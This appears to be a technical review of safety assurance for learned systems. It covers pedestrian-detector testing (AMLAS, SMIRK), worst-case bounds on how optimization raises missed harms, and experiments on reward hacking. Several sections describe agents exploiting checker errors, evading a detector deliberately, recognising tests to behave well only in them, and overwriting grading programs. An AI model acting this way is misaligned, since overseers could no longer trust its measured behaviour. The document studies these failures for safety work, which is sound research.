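Complete coverage can require a very large number of tests. The six features have three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. To bound the miss rate at 1% in a single combination, testers need 299 independent cases without a miss. If every combination is viable, testers need more than 500,000 cases in total. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems, and recommend mathematical proofs as additional evidence where possible.

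AMLAS sets different requirements for the final test data, which it calls "verification data". Testers keep these data away from the developers, and the data must be relevant and accurate but need not be complete or balanced. Paterson and colleagues expect the data to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, and want testers to collect them with an adversarial mindset. This is a good way to find failures, but the overall miss rate on such data is not the miss rate in operation.

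Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four criteria from a safety perspective as an open question. They also say that AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and that reinforcement learning needs further work. AMLAS therefore suits the delivery robot's detector better than its policy. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS does not fully address systems that keep learning in operation.

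### How SMIRK's developers tested it

SMIRK, the simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, has a safety case that follows AMLAS from beginning to end. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the developers limited the task to driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The developers generated their images in the simulator with eight human figures. Each figure crossed the road from both sides, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and also walked or ran along it. This gave 616 scenarios per figure and 4,928 in total. The labels were accurate because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian.

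For balance, the developers compared their figures with Swedish statistics:

| | Population | Pedestrians killed | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young people (0–19) | 23% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Adult men | 39% | 57% | 50% |
| Adult women | 38% | 31% | 37.5% |

They aimed for a mix of people close to that in fatal accidents, but added women to reduce possible gender bias. This mix is defensible for a system meant to prevent deaths, but it would be wrong for estimating how often the detector misses a randomly chosen passer-by.

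No pedestrian figure appears in more than one data set. The detector learned from a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman. The independent testers then used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This separation makes the test harder and more informative, but it also means that the number of images can be misleading. The verification set has 208,884 images, which is plenty for comparing distances or angles, but it has only three cases for testing whether the detector works on people who look different from those in training. Even if none of the three had caused the detector trouble and they were a random sample of pedestrians, the 95% upper bound on the share of pedestrians who do cause trouble would be 63%.

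The developers also tested the whole car. They listed six kinds of pedestrian, five directions of movement, and three options each for starting position, distance, pedestrian speed and car speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios that were meant to include every pair of values. But six kinds of pedestrian and five directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. Only one scenario has someone moving straight towards the car, and that person is the businesswoman.

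SMIRK detected the pedestrian and braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the businesswoman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced its speed. Both collisions were failures of the response rather than the detector, and tests on images alone could not have revealed them.

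### A guard against unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK also has a guard that rejects images unlike its training data. The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the guard rejects the image, the car does not brake, which is meant to prevent emergency braking for objects such as traffic cones.

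On the verification data, the guard cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, which brought the rate below the limit of 0.1% per image. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images. The new rate is still within the 7% limit, so the testers recorded a pass.

The average does not show how much the figures differed. The guard discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the construction worker, possibly because his work clothes differed from the casual and office wear used in training. All the figures performed the same movements, so he should appear in about a third of the images within 50 metres, or roughly 31,000. The guard therefore raised his miss rate at that range to about 8%, above the limit. The testers checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered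 the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

The guard also affected the results on the requirement for image sequences. In 2.3% of five-image sequences, the detector with the guard missed a pedestrian more than once. The written requirement allows 1%, but the results table uses a limit of 3% and lists the result as a pass.

The delivery robot's operator should reverse SMIRK's rule and treat an unfamiliar image as a possible violation. Otherwise, a close pass would not count toward the constraint whenever something made the person look unfamiliar. Reversing the rule would produce more false alarms, so the operator would have to collect more training data on harmless scenes that the guard flags as unfamiliar.

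Even without the guard, SMIRK's detector does worse on pedestrians at the edge of the image than it does on average. In 1,031 of the verification images, the pedestrian is entering or leaving the camera's view and touches the edge. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of these, or 16%. The total number of misses within 50 metres is also 165, so these images probably account for all of them.

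People were rarely at the edge of the image in SMIRK's tests, because the car stood still during recording and the pedestrians followed fixed paths. A delivery robot can put someone at the edge of its image just by turning. If half of the robot's close passes involved a person at the edge, the miss rate would rise from 0.18% to about 8%, assuming SMIRK's error rates.

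## How optimization makes missed harm more frequent

The delivery robot's safety argument assumes that missed violations are no more frequent under the agent than under the reference policy. If the robot turns in ways that put more people at the edge of its camera image, it breaks this assumption, whatever its reason for turning. But the reason affects how far the rate of missed violations can rise and how engineers might notice the increase.

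### Four ways the cases can change

The robot's surroundings can change while its behavior stays the same. In December the sun is low for more of the working day, so more close passes happen in low sun. Seasonal changes are unrelated to the detector's weaknesses, so they can lower the number of misses as easily as raise it.

Choosing among candidate routes can also change which cases occur, even in a robot that learns nothing, because a route that cuts close to someone the detector has missed is faster. Wang and colleagues describe the same tendency in systems that plan with a learned model of the world, where optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

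If the robot does learn, the advantage can compound over many trials. Suppose each round of training raises the odds of a missed close pass by 10%. If misses start at 0.01% of trips, an audit after 10 rounds would find them on less than 0.03%, but the rate would reach about 1.2% after 50 rounds and 58% after 100. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feedback covariate shift" when the cases a system will meet depend on data it has already collected.

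An agent could also evade the detector deliberately. It would need a model of the detector to predict which violations would go unreported, and it would then choose those. It would not need to have tried them before, so the training logs might contain no trace of them. It might also recognise tests and behave well in them, and then the rates engineers measured would not apply in service.

Optimization can make missed harm more frequent even if the robot does not intend to evade the detector. A robot can learn to pass people closely in the shade without representing the detector at all. The bounds on missed harm are the same with or without intent, because they depend on how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change, not on why they change.

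### When no action becomes much more likely

For simplicity, we treat the robot's choice of route in a situation x as a single action a. The likelihood ratio of a route is its probability under the optimized policy π divided by its probability under the reference policy π₀. Let m(x, a) be the probability that the resulting trip contains a missed violation. Let p be the share of trips with a missed violation under π₀, and q the share under π.

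Trips under the reference policy determine q if each trip counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio. A route that is now three times as likely counts three times. If no ratio exceeds β, then

q = Eπ₀[(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) · m(x, a)] ≤ β · Eπ₀[m(x, a)] = βp.

Missed harm therefore becomes at most β times as frequent. If p is 1 in 10,000 and no route becomes more than five times as likely, at most 5 trips in 10,000 contain a missed violation. Engineers can use this bound without knowing where the detector's blind spots are.

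The bound assumes that the surroundings stay the same. If winter makes some situations up to three times as common, the bound becomes 3βp. The bound also fails if the robot takes a route that the reference policy never took, because the ratio for that route is infinite and tests under the reference policy provide no evidence about it.

The bound comes from work on "quantilizers", which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that people demonstrated, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof that, for any policy that stays within the demonstrated actions, some pattern of hidden harm fits the demonstrations and reaches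 the bound. In that pattern, all the hidden harm lies in the actions whose probability rose the most.

The ratio has to cover the whole trip, because small changes at each step multiply. If a trip consists of 50 decisions and the robot becomes 1.1 times as likely to make each one, the whole sequence becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that a small change in how an agent acts can greatly change which states it reaches.

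### The fastest of 100 routes

Suppose the robot's software draws 100 routes that the detector passes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a missed violation. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 in 100. If routes with a missed violation are always faster than the others, the software picks one whenever the draw contains one. About 1 trip in 100 then breaks the rule, ten times the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the figure would be 63%.

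Sampling only from routes that pass the detector can raise the rate of missed violations before optimization begins. If false alarms remove half of all candidates, missed violations are twice as common among the rest, and choosing the fastest of 100 remaining routes multiplies this higher rate.

How much selection raises the rate depends on how fast the missed violations are. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact likelihood ratio for the best of n candidates,

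n · Fⁿ⁻¹,

where F is the share of candidates that score no higher. For n = 100, the fastest possible route becomes 100 times as likely. A route faster than 99% of the others becomes 37 times as likely, but a route faster than 95% becomes less likely than before, because a faster one is usually available.

If the routes with missed violations are all in the fastest tenth and spread evenly across it, the software picks one on about 1 trip in 1,000. If speed and missed violations are unrelated, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If the routes with missed violations are all in the slower half, the software almost never picks one.

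Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same kind of selection when a learned reward model scores a language model's answers. Their bound on the loss from choosing the best of N answers includes one term that shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows in proportion to √(N · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. They prove that the loss grows at about this rate for some problems, because large samples include rare answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

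More candidates can therefore help at first and do damage later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by the point after which the true reward falls while the measured reward and the distance from the reference policy keep rising. Huang and colleagues warn that engineers may be unable to tell where this point is, especially for a single question.

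### Bounds from an average change

Engineers rarely know the largest likelihood ratio of a policy that has trained over many rounds. They often measure an average change instead. Writing r for the likelihood ratio, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Eπ₀[(r − 1)²].

Some papers, including that of Huang and colleagues, use half this quantity. Since r − 1 averages zero under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

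q − p = Eπ₀[(r − 1)(m − p)] ≤ √(χ² · p(1 − p)).

With p = 0.0001 and χ² = 100, the right-hand side is about √0.01 = 0.1, so missed harm can rise from 1 trip in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln r under the optimized policy, and its unit is the nat. To bound a rare event with it, sort all trips into those with a missed violation and those without. Merging outcomes in this way can only lower the divergence, so

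q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

For p = 0.0001 and q = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.6 × ln 6,000 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about 4.85. A KL divergence of 4.9 nats therefore allows a missed violation on about 60% of trips.

The choice among 100 routes shows how much information the averages lose. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that choosing the best of n has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) and a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had used the KL formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. Starting from a missed violation on 1 trip in 10,000, the limits are:

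| What engineers know about the choice among 100 routes | Value, at most | Trips with a missed violation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 7% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 47% |

The selection is the same in every row, and it can never produce a missed-violation rate above 1%. But an engineer who knew only that the KL divergence was 3.6 nats could not rule out a rate of 47%, because another policy with the same divergence could reach it by making missed violations several thousand times as likely.

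### Why a small average can hide a large change

Suppose training raises missed violations from 1 trip in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and leaves the relative frequencies of all other trips unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, a hundredth of the divergence from choosing among 100 routes. It is small because about 99% of trips are almost as likely as before, and the logarithm turns the hundredfold rise in the rest into a factor of only 4.6. In general, raising an event's probability from p to a much larger but still small q gives a KL divergence of about q · ln(q/p) nats (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

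The chi-squared divergence of the same change is about 0.98, because it squares the ratio, whereas KL takes its logarithm. This is why *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes replacing KL with chi-squared to keep a policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) compares KL bounds with bounds from the Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic form of chi-squared. KL bounds are better for typical events, but Rényi bounds are better when the event is sufficiently rare. Computing both and using the lower one takes little extra computation.

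Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh applies to bounded rewards, gives a simpler KL bound that is looser still for rare events. It limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats this allows a rise of 10 percentage points, whereas the bound that uses p allows a rise to about 0.6%. Any such limit holds only in the context where engineers measured the divergence. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) train their model with a safety prompt and test it without one. A small divergence with the prompt would not limit the rate of unsafe answers without it.

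Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy protects much better against acts that the policy would practically never take. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model would score highly. Their reference language model would produce the highest-scoring text they found with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence for a tiny gain in average reward. A violation that already happens on 1 trip in 10,000 doesn't have this protection.

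### The pull towards the detector's boundary

Optimization can raise the miss rate even if the detector has no blind spots. Suppose the robot estimates its distance from people with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A cautious reference policy keeps the robot an estimated 1.5 metres away. The robot's true distance is below a metre on fewer than one pass in a million, so tests find almost no misses.

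Passing closer saves time, and the filter allows any pass with an estimated distance of at least a metre, so the fastest permitted pass is at an estimated distance of exactly a metre. If true distances just above and just below a metre are about equally common, about half of these passes are too close. The robot now operates where the detector is least certain, even though the camera and detector haven't changed.

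These violations are frequent but small, averaging about 8 centimetres. The operator can reduce them by adding a margin. Requiring an estimated distance of 1.3 metres cuts the share of passes closer than a metre to about 1 in 700, though it takes some extra time. A margin does little about a blind spot, where the detector may estimate with high confidence that a person standing next to the robot is three metres away.

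In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that the same thing happens to language models behind a safety filter. The filter gives each answer a score t between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and blocks it at 0.5 or above. If training rewards a model for getting answers past the filter, an answer that scores just under 0.5 is good enough. Near that threshold, a small scoring error can make the filter block a harmless answer or pass a harmful one.

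Their theorem gives conditions under which the boundary is the worst place to be. Let U₀(t) be the value of showing an answer with score t, and U₁(t) the value of blocking it. If U₀ never rises with t, U₁ never falls, and the cutoff is where they are equal, then the value of the better choice, max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}, is lowest at the cutoff. Ball and Haupt therefore train the model with the reward

helpfulness + |t − 0.5|,

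which pays for distance from the cutoff in either direction. They call the method Boundary Guidance. A clearly harmful answer earns the bonus too, because the filter can easily block it.

They trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then judged what came through the filter, and a blocked answer counted as harmless but unhelpful. They also tried a version that left out the helpfulness term, and one that used the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the latter rewarded answers that the filter scored as more unsafe, and for a harmless prompt, answers that it scored as safer. The average harmfulness scores were:

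| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Without the helpfulness term | Reward depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in every model, and no model became significantly less helpful. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model scored low on harmfulness by refusing almost everything. When the reward depended on the prompt, harmfulness rose in three of the four models. Those three refused harmful requests less often and gave more explicit answers. The filter missed some of these answers, so making harm obvious is a risky strategy with such a detector.

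The comparison was with models that had no additional training. Ball and Haupt did not train models only to get past the filter, so their results do not measure how strongly such training pulls answers towards the boundary. They also report only one training run for each setting.

Boundary Guidance gives the same full bonus to a harmless answer and to a harmful one if the filter scores both near 0. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could make such harmful answers more common if the filter is confidently wrong about some type of harm. The method may therefore reduce errors near the cutoff while increasing those far from it.

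### When missed harm pays and the agent can reach it

All the bounds describe the worst arrangement of the detector's misses, and real arrangements are often much better. Crowdworkers who checked Safe RLHF's final model found far fewer harmful answers than before training, although the method's cost model misclassified about one answer in seven. The worst case becomes realistic when harm that the detector misses increases the agent's reward and the agent can reach it.

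The frequency of missed violations depends strongly on how much extra reward they earn. Suppose engineers train a policy to maximize reward minus w times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Mroueh gives the best policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^(R/w), where R is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all other trips earn the same reward and a missed violation earns Δ more, its odds rise by a factor of e^(Δ/w). Starting from 1 in 10,000, missed violations stay at that rate for Δ = 0, rise to about 1.5% for Δ = 5w, and reach 69% for Δ = 10w.

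Kwa and colleagues model the measured reward as true value plus error. They show that relaxing the KL penalty increases true value without limit if true value and error are independent, both have light tails (roughly, extreme values are very rare), and true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the reference policy.

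The robot can't reach that extreme, because a trip can save only so much time. Its errors also aren't independent of harm, because passing close to someone both saves time and breaks the rule. This is common wherever a safety constraint matters, since an operator hardly needs a constraint against harm that slows the robot down. Kwa and colleagues also say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice for reward models.

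The operator can replace the worst case with an estimate by checking how fast the trips with missed violations are. Suppose an independent observer finds 100 missed violations in a million trips under the reference policy, with 40 of them spread over the fastest 1% of trips. Choosing the fastest of 100 trips makes trips in that 1% about 63.4 times as likely on average, and all other trips about 0.37 times as likely. Missed violations then become about 26 times as frequent (0.4 × 63.4 + 0.6 × 0.37). They occur in about 26 trips in 10,000, which is well below the worst case of 100 but still above the operator's limit of 10.

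A robot can easily encounter violations that the detector misses if they already happen on 1 trip in 10,000. A training run of 100,000 trips would include about ten of them even if the robot's behaviour never changed. Much rarer missed violations may never come up in training, but their rarity gives little protection against an agent that models the detector, because it can work out where the detector fails without having encountered those failures.

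## What optimizers have done with a checker's errors

The worst-case bounds leave open how often training actually makes use of a checker's errors. Some of the early evidence comes from robots.

### Robots rewarded by a success classifier

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and it is hard to write a program that recognises a neatly draped cloth or a book on a shelf. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe a common way round this. A user supplies camera images of success and failure, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The robot's reward in state s is then

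log p(success | s),

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to success. The reward is near zero when the classifier is confident of success and strongly negative when it is confident of failure.

A policy trained with a success classifier as its reward can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the classifier reports success although the robot has not done the task. Singh and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work, and add that preventing the problem would require failure examples covering every possible state. Their explanation is that the policy seeks out states with a high predicted probability of success, so it avoids good states that the classifier wrongly rejects but keeps returning to bad states that the classifier wrongly accepts. Their method asks people to label the states that the classifier scores highest, which worked better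 than asking about the states where it was least certain.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulated agents. They rewarded the agents using a model that compares a recording of an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. The model gave high scores even when the researchers reversed the recording or negated the instruction. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, and neglected the harder ones that needed good timing. When the researchers built artificial reward models with only one kind of error, wrong approvals reduced the agents' final scores more than wrong rejections did.

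A wrongly approved success is like a missed harm, because both give the agent more reward than its behaviour deserves. But the incentives differ. A success classifier rejects nearly everything an untrained robot does, so the robot earns little until it finds a state the classifier approves, and a wrongly approved state may be easier to reach than a real success. The delivery robot's harm detector reports nothing on the great majority of trips, so the robot can earn a good reward without ever encountering one of the detector's errors. It gains from a missed harm only if causing the harm saves time. Exploitation may therefore be less common with harm detectors than with success classifiers, except where undetected harm increases the reward.

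Most later experiments use language models and a checker that decides whether an answer is correct. They show how training responds when the checker approves incorrect answers. Applying their results to a constraint on harm requires a further inference.

### Errors that the model cannot influence

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checkers used to train language models. In this training, a model writes several answers to a question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The checker may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a set of software tests, or another language model acting as a judge. The training algorithm then compares the rewards for answers to the same question and makes the higher-rewarded answers more likely.

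An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let a be the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, and b the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct answer earns 1 − b, so the advantage of being correct is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

A checker's advantage is the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, its advantage falls from 1 to 0.8, which weakens the training signal but still favours correct answers. The model learns nothing when the advantage is zero, and training favours wrong answers when it is negative.

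Experimental results mostly match the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, leaving an advantage of only 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In other experiments, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

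A detector's errors are dangerous when they depend on something the agent can change. If the delivery robot's detector instead missed 1% of close passes at random, the robot could not raise the miss rate, and missed violations would become more frequent only if close passes did.

### Planted triggers in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by planting them in a perfect checker. They trained language models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program had the right answer to every question, so the researchers could follow true accuracy throughout training. They changed the checker to also accept wrong answers with a particular property, the trigger. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step.

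Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new questions:

| What the checker wrongly accepted in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

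With "python" as the trigger, both models ended up far less accurate than before training. The damage came from the way of answering they learned along with the word, not from the word itself. They wrote something like a Python program and then made up its output. The models trained with "certainly" as the trigger kept much of their skill because the word usually introduced an ordinary worked solution. They stopped improving because nearly every answer earned full reward, so training could not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

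The checker that accepted near misses had a similar effect. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. Halving the accepted range, to only above or only below the right answer, made the outcome worse, especially for OLMo. The checker with the narrower range wrongly accepted fewer answers before training, so choosing a checker by its error rate at that point would have meant choosing the more damaging one.

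### What made a trigger damaging

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of all the answers that contain it. An answer's true advantage is its correctness (1 or 0) minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, its true advantage is about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

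They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

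Phrases associated with good answers spread during training, whether they were initially common or rare, and accuracy levelled off. Common phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the sum. Rare phrases associated with bad answers mostly died out, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

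The trigger's initial frequency probably matters because correct answers also earn rewards, so the trigger has to compete with them. If answers are independent, a phrase that occurs in 12.8% of answers will appear in at least one of four answers for 42% of questions, compared with only 22% for a phrase that occurs in 5.9% of answers.

Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors but do not multiply them, and the results for the four phrases don't fit a simple product. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did the least damage, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which did the most. The other two phrases have positive products, 0.033 and 0.011, and did moderate damage. An engineer can learn something from both the sign of the advantage and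 the initial frequency that is lost in the product.

Even the rare phrases occurred in at least 5% of answers, whereas the delivery robot's missed violations occur on 0.01% of trips under the reference policy. At that rate, the main experiment's 128,000 answers would contain only about 13 examples. The results for these phrases therefore provide little evidence about whether training would reinforce such rare behaviour.

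The reliability of the checker's errors also mattered. When "python" made the checker accept wrong answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that a reliable trigger earns the full reward every time, which doing the arithmetic can never beat, whereas a trigger that works half the time earns less than arithmetic that is right more than half the time. The plateaus caused by "Certainly" and near misses also became less severe as the errors became less reliable.

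For the delivery robot, this means that a higher penalty can deter close passes in shade only if the detector reports some of them.

A trigger also has no effect if the model never produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. With another planted error, the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range. In most settings it accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout, apparently because the models had trouble controlling answer length precisely. The models exploited this error more when the range was around 300, close to the length answers reached under a perfect checker.

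False alarms had a milder effect, as they did in the robot studies. One checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program identifying the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, and the main results held. However, the errors were artificial, and arithmetic is an unusually clean task.

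### Errors that nobody planted

Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs by Li, Wu and Liu in which another language model judged answers to mathematics questions with a yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, which the models settled on within about 170 steps because the judge accepted them. Empty answers accounted for 88% of the judge's wrong approvals. An empty answer is about the easiest output a model can produce, and it is the same for every question.

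The ten runs used different random seeds, and half of them did not collapse. A developer who trained only one model could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

A checker that is a fixed program can also have exploitable errors. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, the task was to find a general rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tested only whether the examples received the right labels. Some models listed each example's label instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. True performance and the checker's reward began to diverge at about step 250. The checker did what its designers had specified, so the problem resembles the wrong labels in the robot's detector more than its wrong verdicts.

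In some training environments, the model can overwrite the program that grades it. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to do so in *Countdown-Code*. They also trained six models beforehand on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

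### Telling exploitation from a steady bias

A checker that overrates a model's answers may have overrated them from the start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges that score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. It models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise, and defines exploitation as training that increases the bias part without improving true quality.

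*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers twice every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant amount, so a widening gap between the two suggests that the model is learning what the training judge overrates. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, which limits the method's accuracy.

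Gupta and Joshi cite an example from medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

The corresponding measurement for the delivery robot is the detector's miss rate at several points in training, with an independent observer replacing the stronger judge. A single measurement at the end could not show whether training had raised the miss rate.

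### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for growth of this kind and did not find it. The tasks were short programming exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per exercise. A wrong program can pass these tests, but an extended collection with about 105 tests per exercise catches many of the wrong programs.

Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extended tests, using the same 250 exercises and amount of computation. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, five random seeds and 400 training steps. When models trained on the original tests, about 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests in the first quarter of training, and 15.2% in the last quarter. This difference is small enough to be chance. On new exercises, the models trained on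 the extended tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75.

Because 400 steps may be too few, Zhang ran two other model families for 800 steps with three seeds each. Neither family met the criterion for growth set in advance. The result is convincing for one family, but for the other, the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

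Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that had failed the extended tests, and found that just under half were actually wrong. In most of the other cases, the extended tests or their settings were at fault. Training also had opportunities to reinforce wrong programs, because on about one in eight of the questions where any program was rewarded, every rewarded program failed the extended tests.

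Two features of the task may explain why the errors did not spread. The tests had different weaknesses from one exercise to the next, so no single trick worked on many of them. Even for the exercise with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different. Wrong programs also earned the same reward as correct ones, 1, and the earlier calculation with a KL penalty predicts no growth when a missed violation earns nothing extra. A delivery robot does gain something by passing too close to someone, so Zhang's result is not evidence that the robot won't exploit its detector's errors.

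A safety constraint can fail even if training doesn't increase the detector's error rate. If 15% of a system's approved actions were harmful before training and 15% are harmful afterwards, the system has not learned to exploit the detector, but it still violates the constraint.

### Biases never found and plans no worse

Gupta and Joshi report experiments on rubrics in which a judge had eight planted biases. Models exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. A test that stopped at 100 steps would have missed some of the six, so the result for the other two shows only that the models did not find them in the time they had.

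In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) examined a planner, which chooses actions by searching and does no further learning. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The planner used one learned model to predict the results of actions and another, the "barrier", as the detector, which estimated the robot's distance from the nearest hazard.

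Younger compared planners that draw many random action sequences and keep the best with a planner that takes a good random plan and improves it mathematically. All the planners overestimated their future reward by about the same amount, roughly 2 points, although the improved plan might be expected to exploit the models' errors more. Over 720 episodes, the improving planner had 12 violations that the barrier did not flag in advance, compared with 5 to 13 for the random planners. None of the differences was statistically clear.

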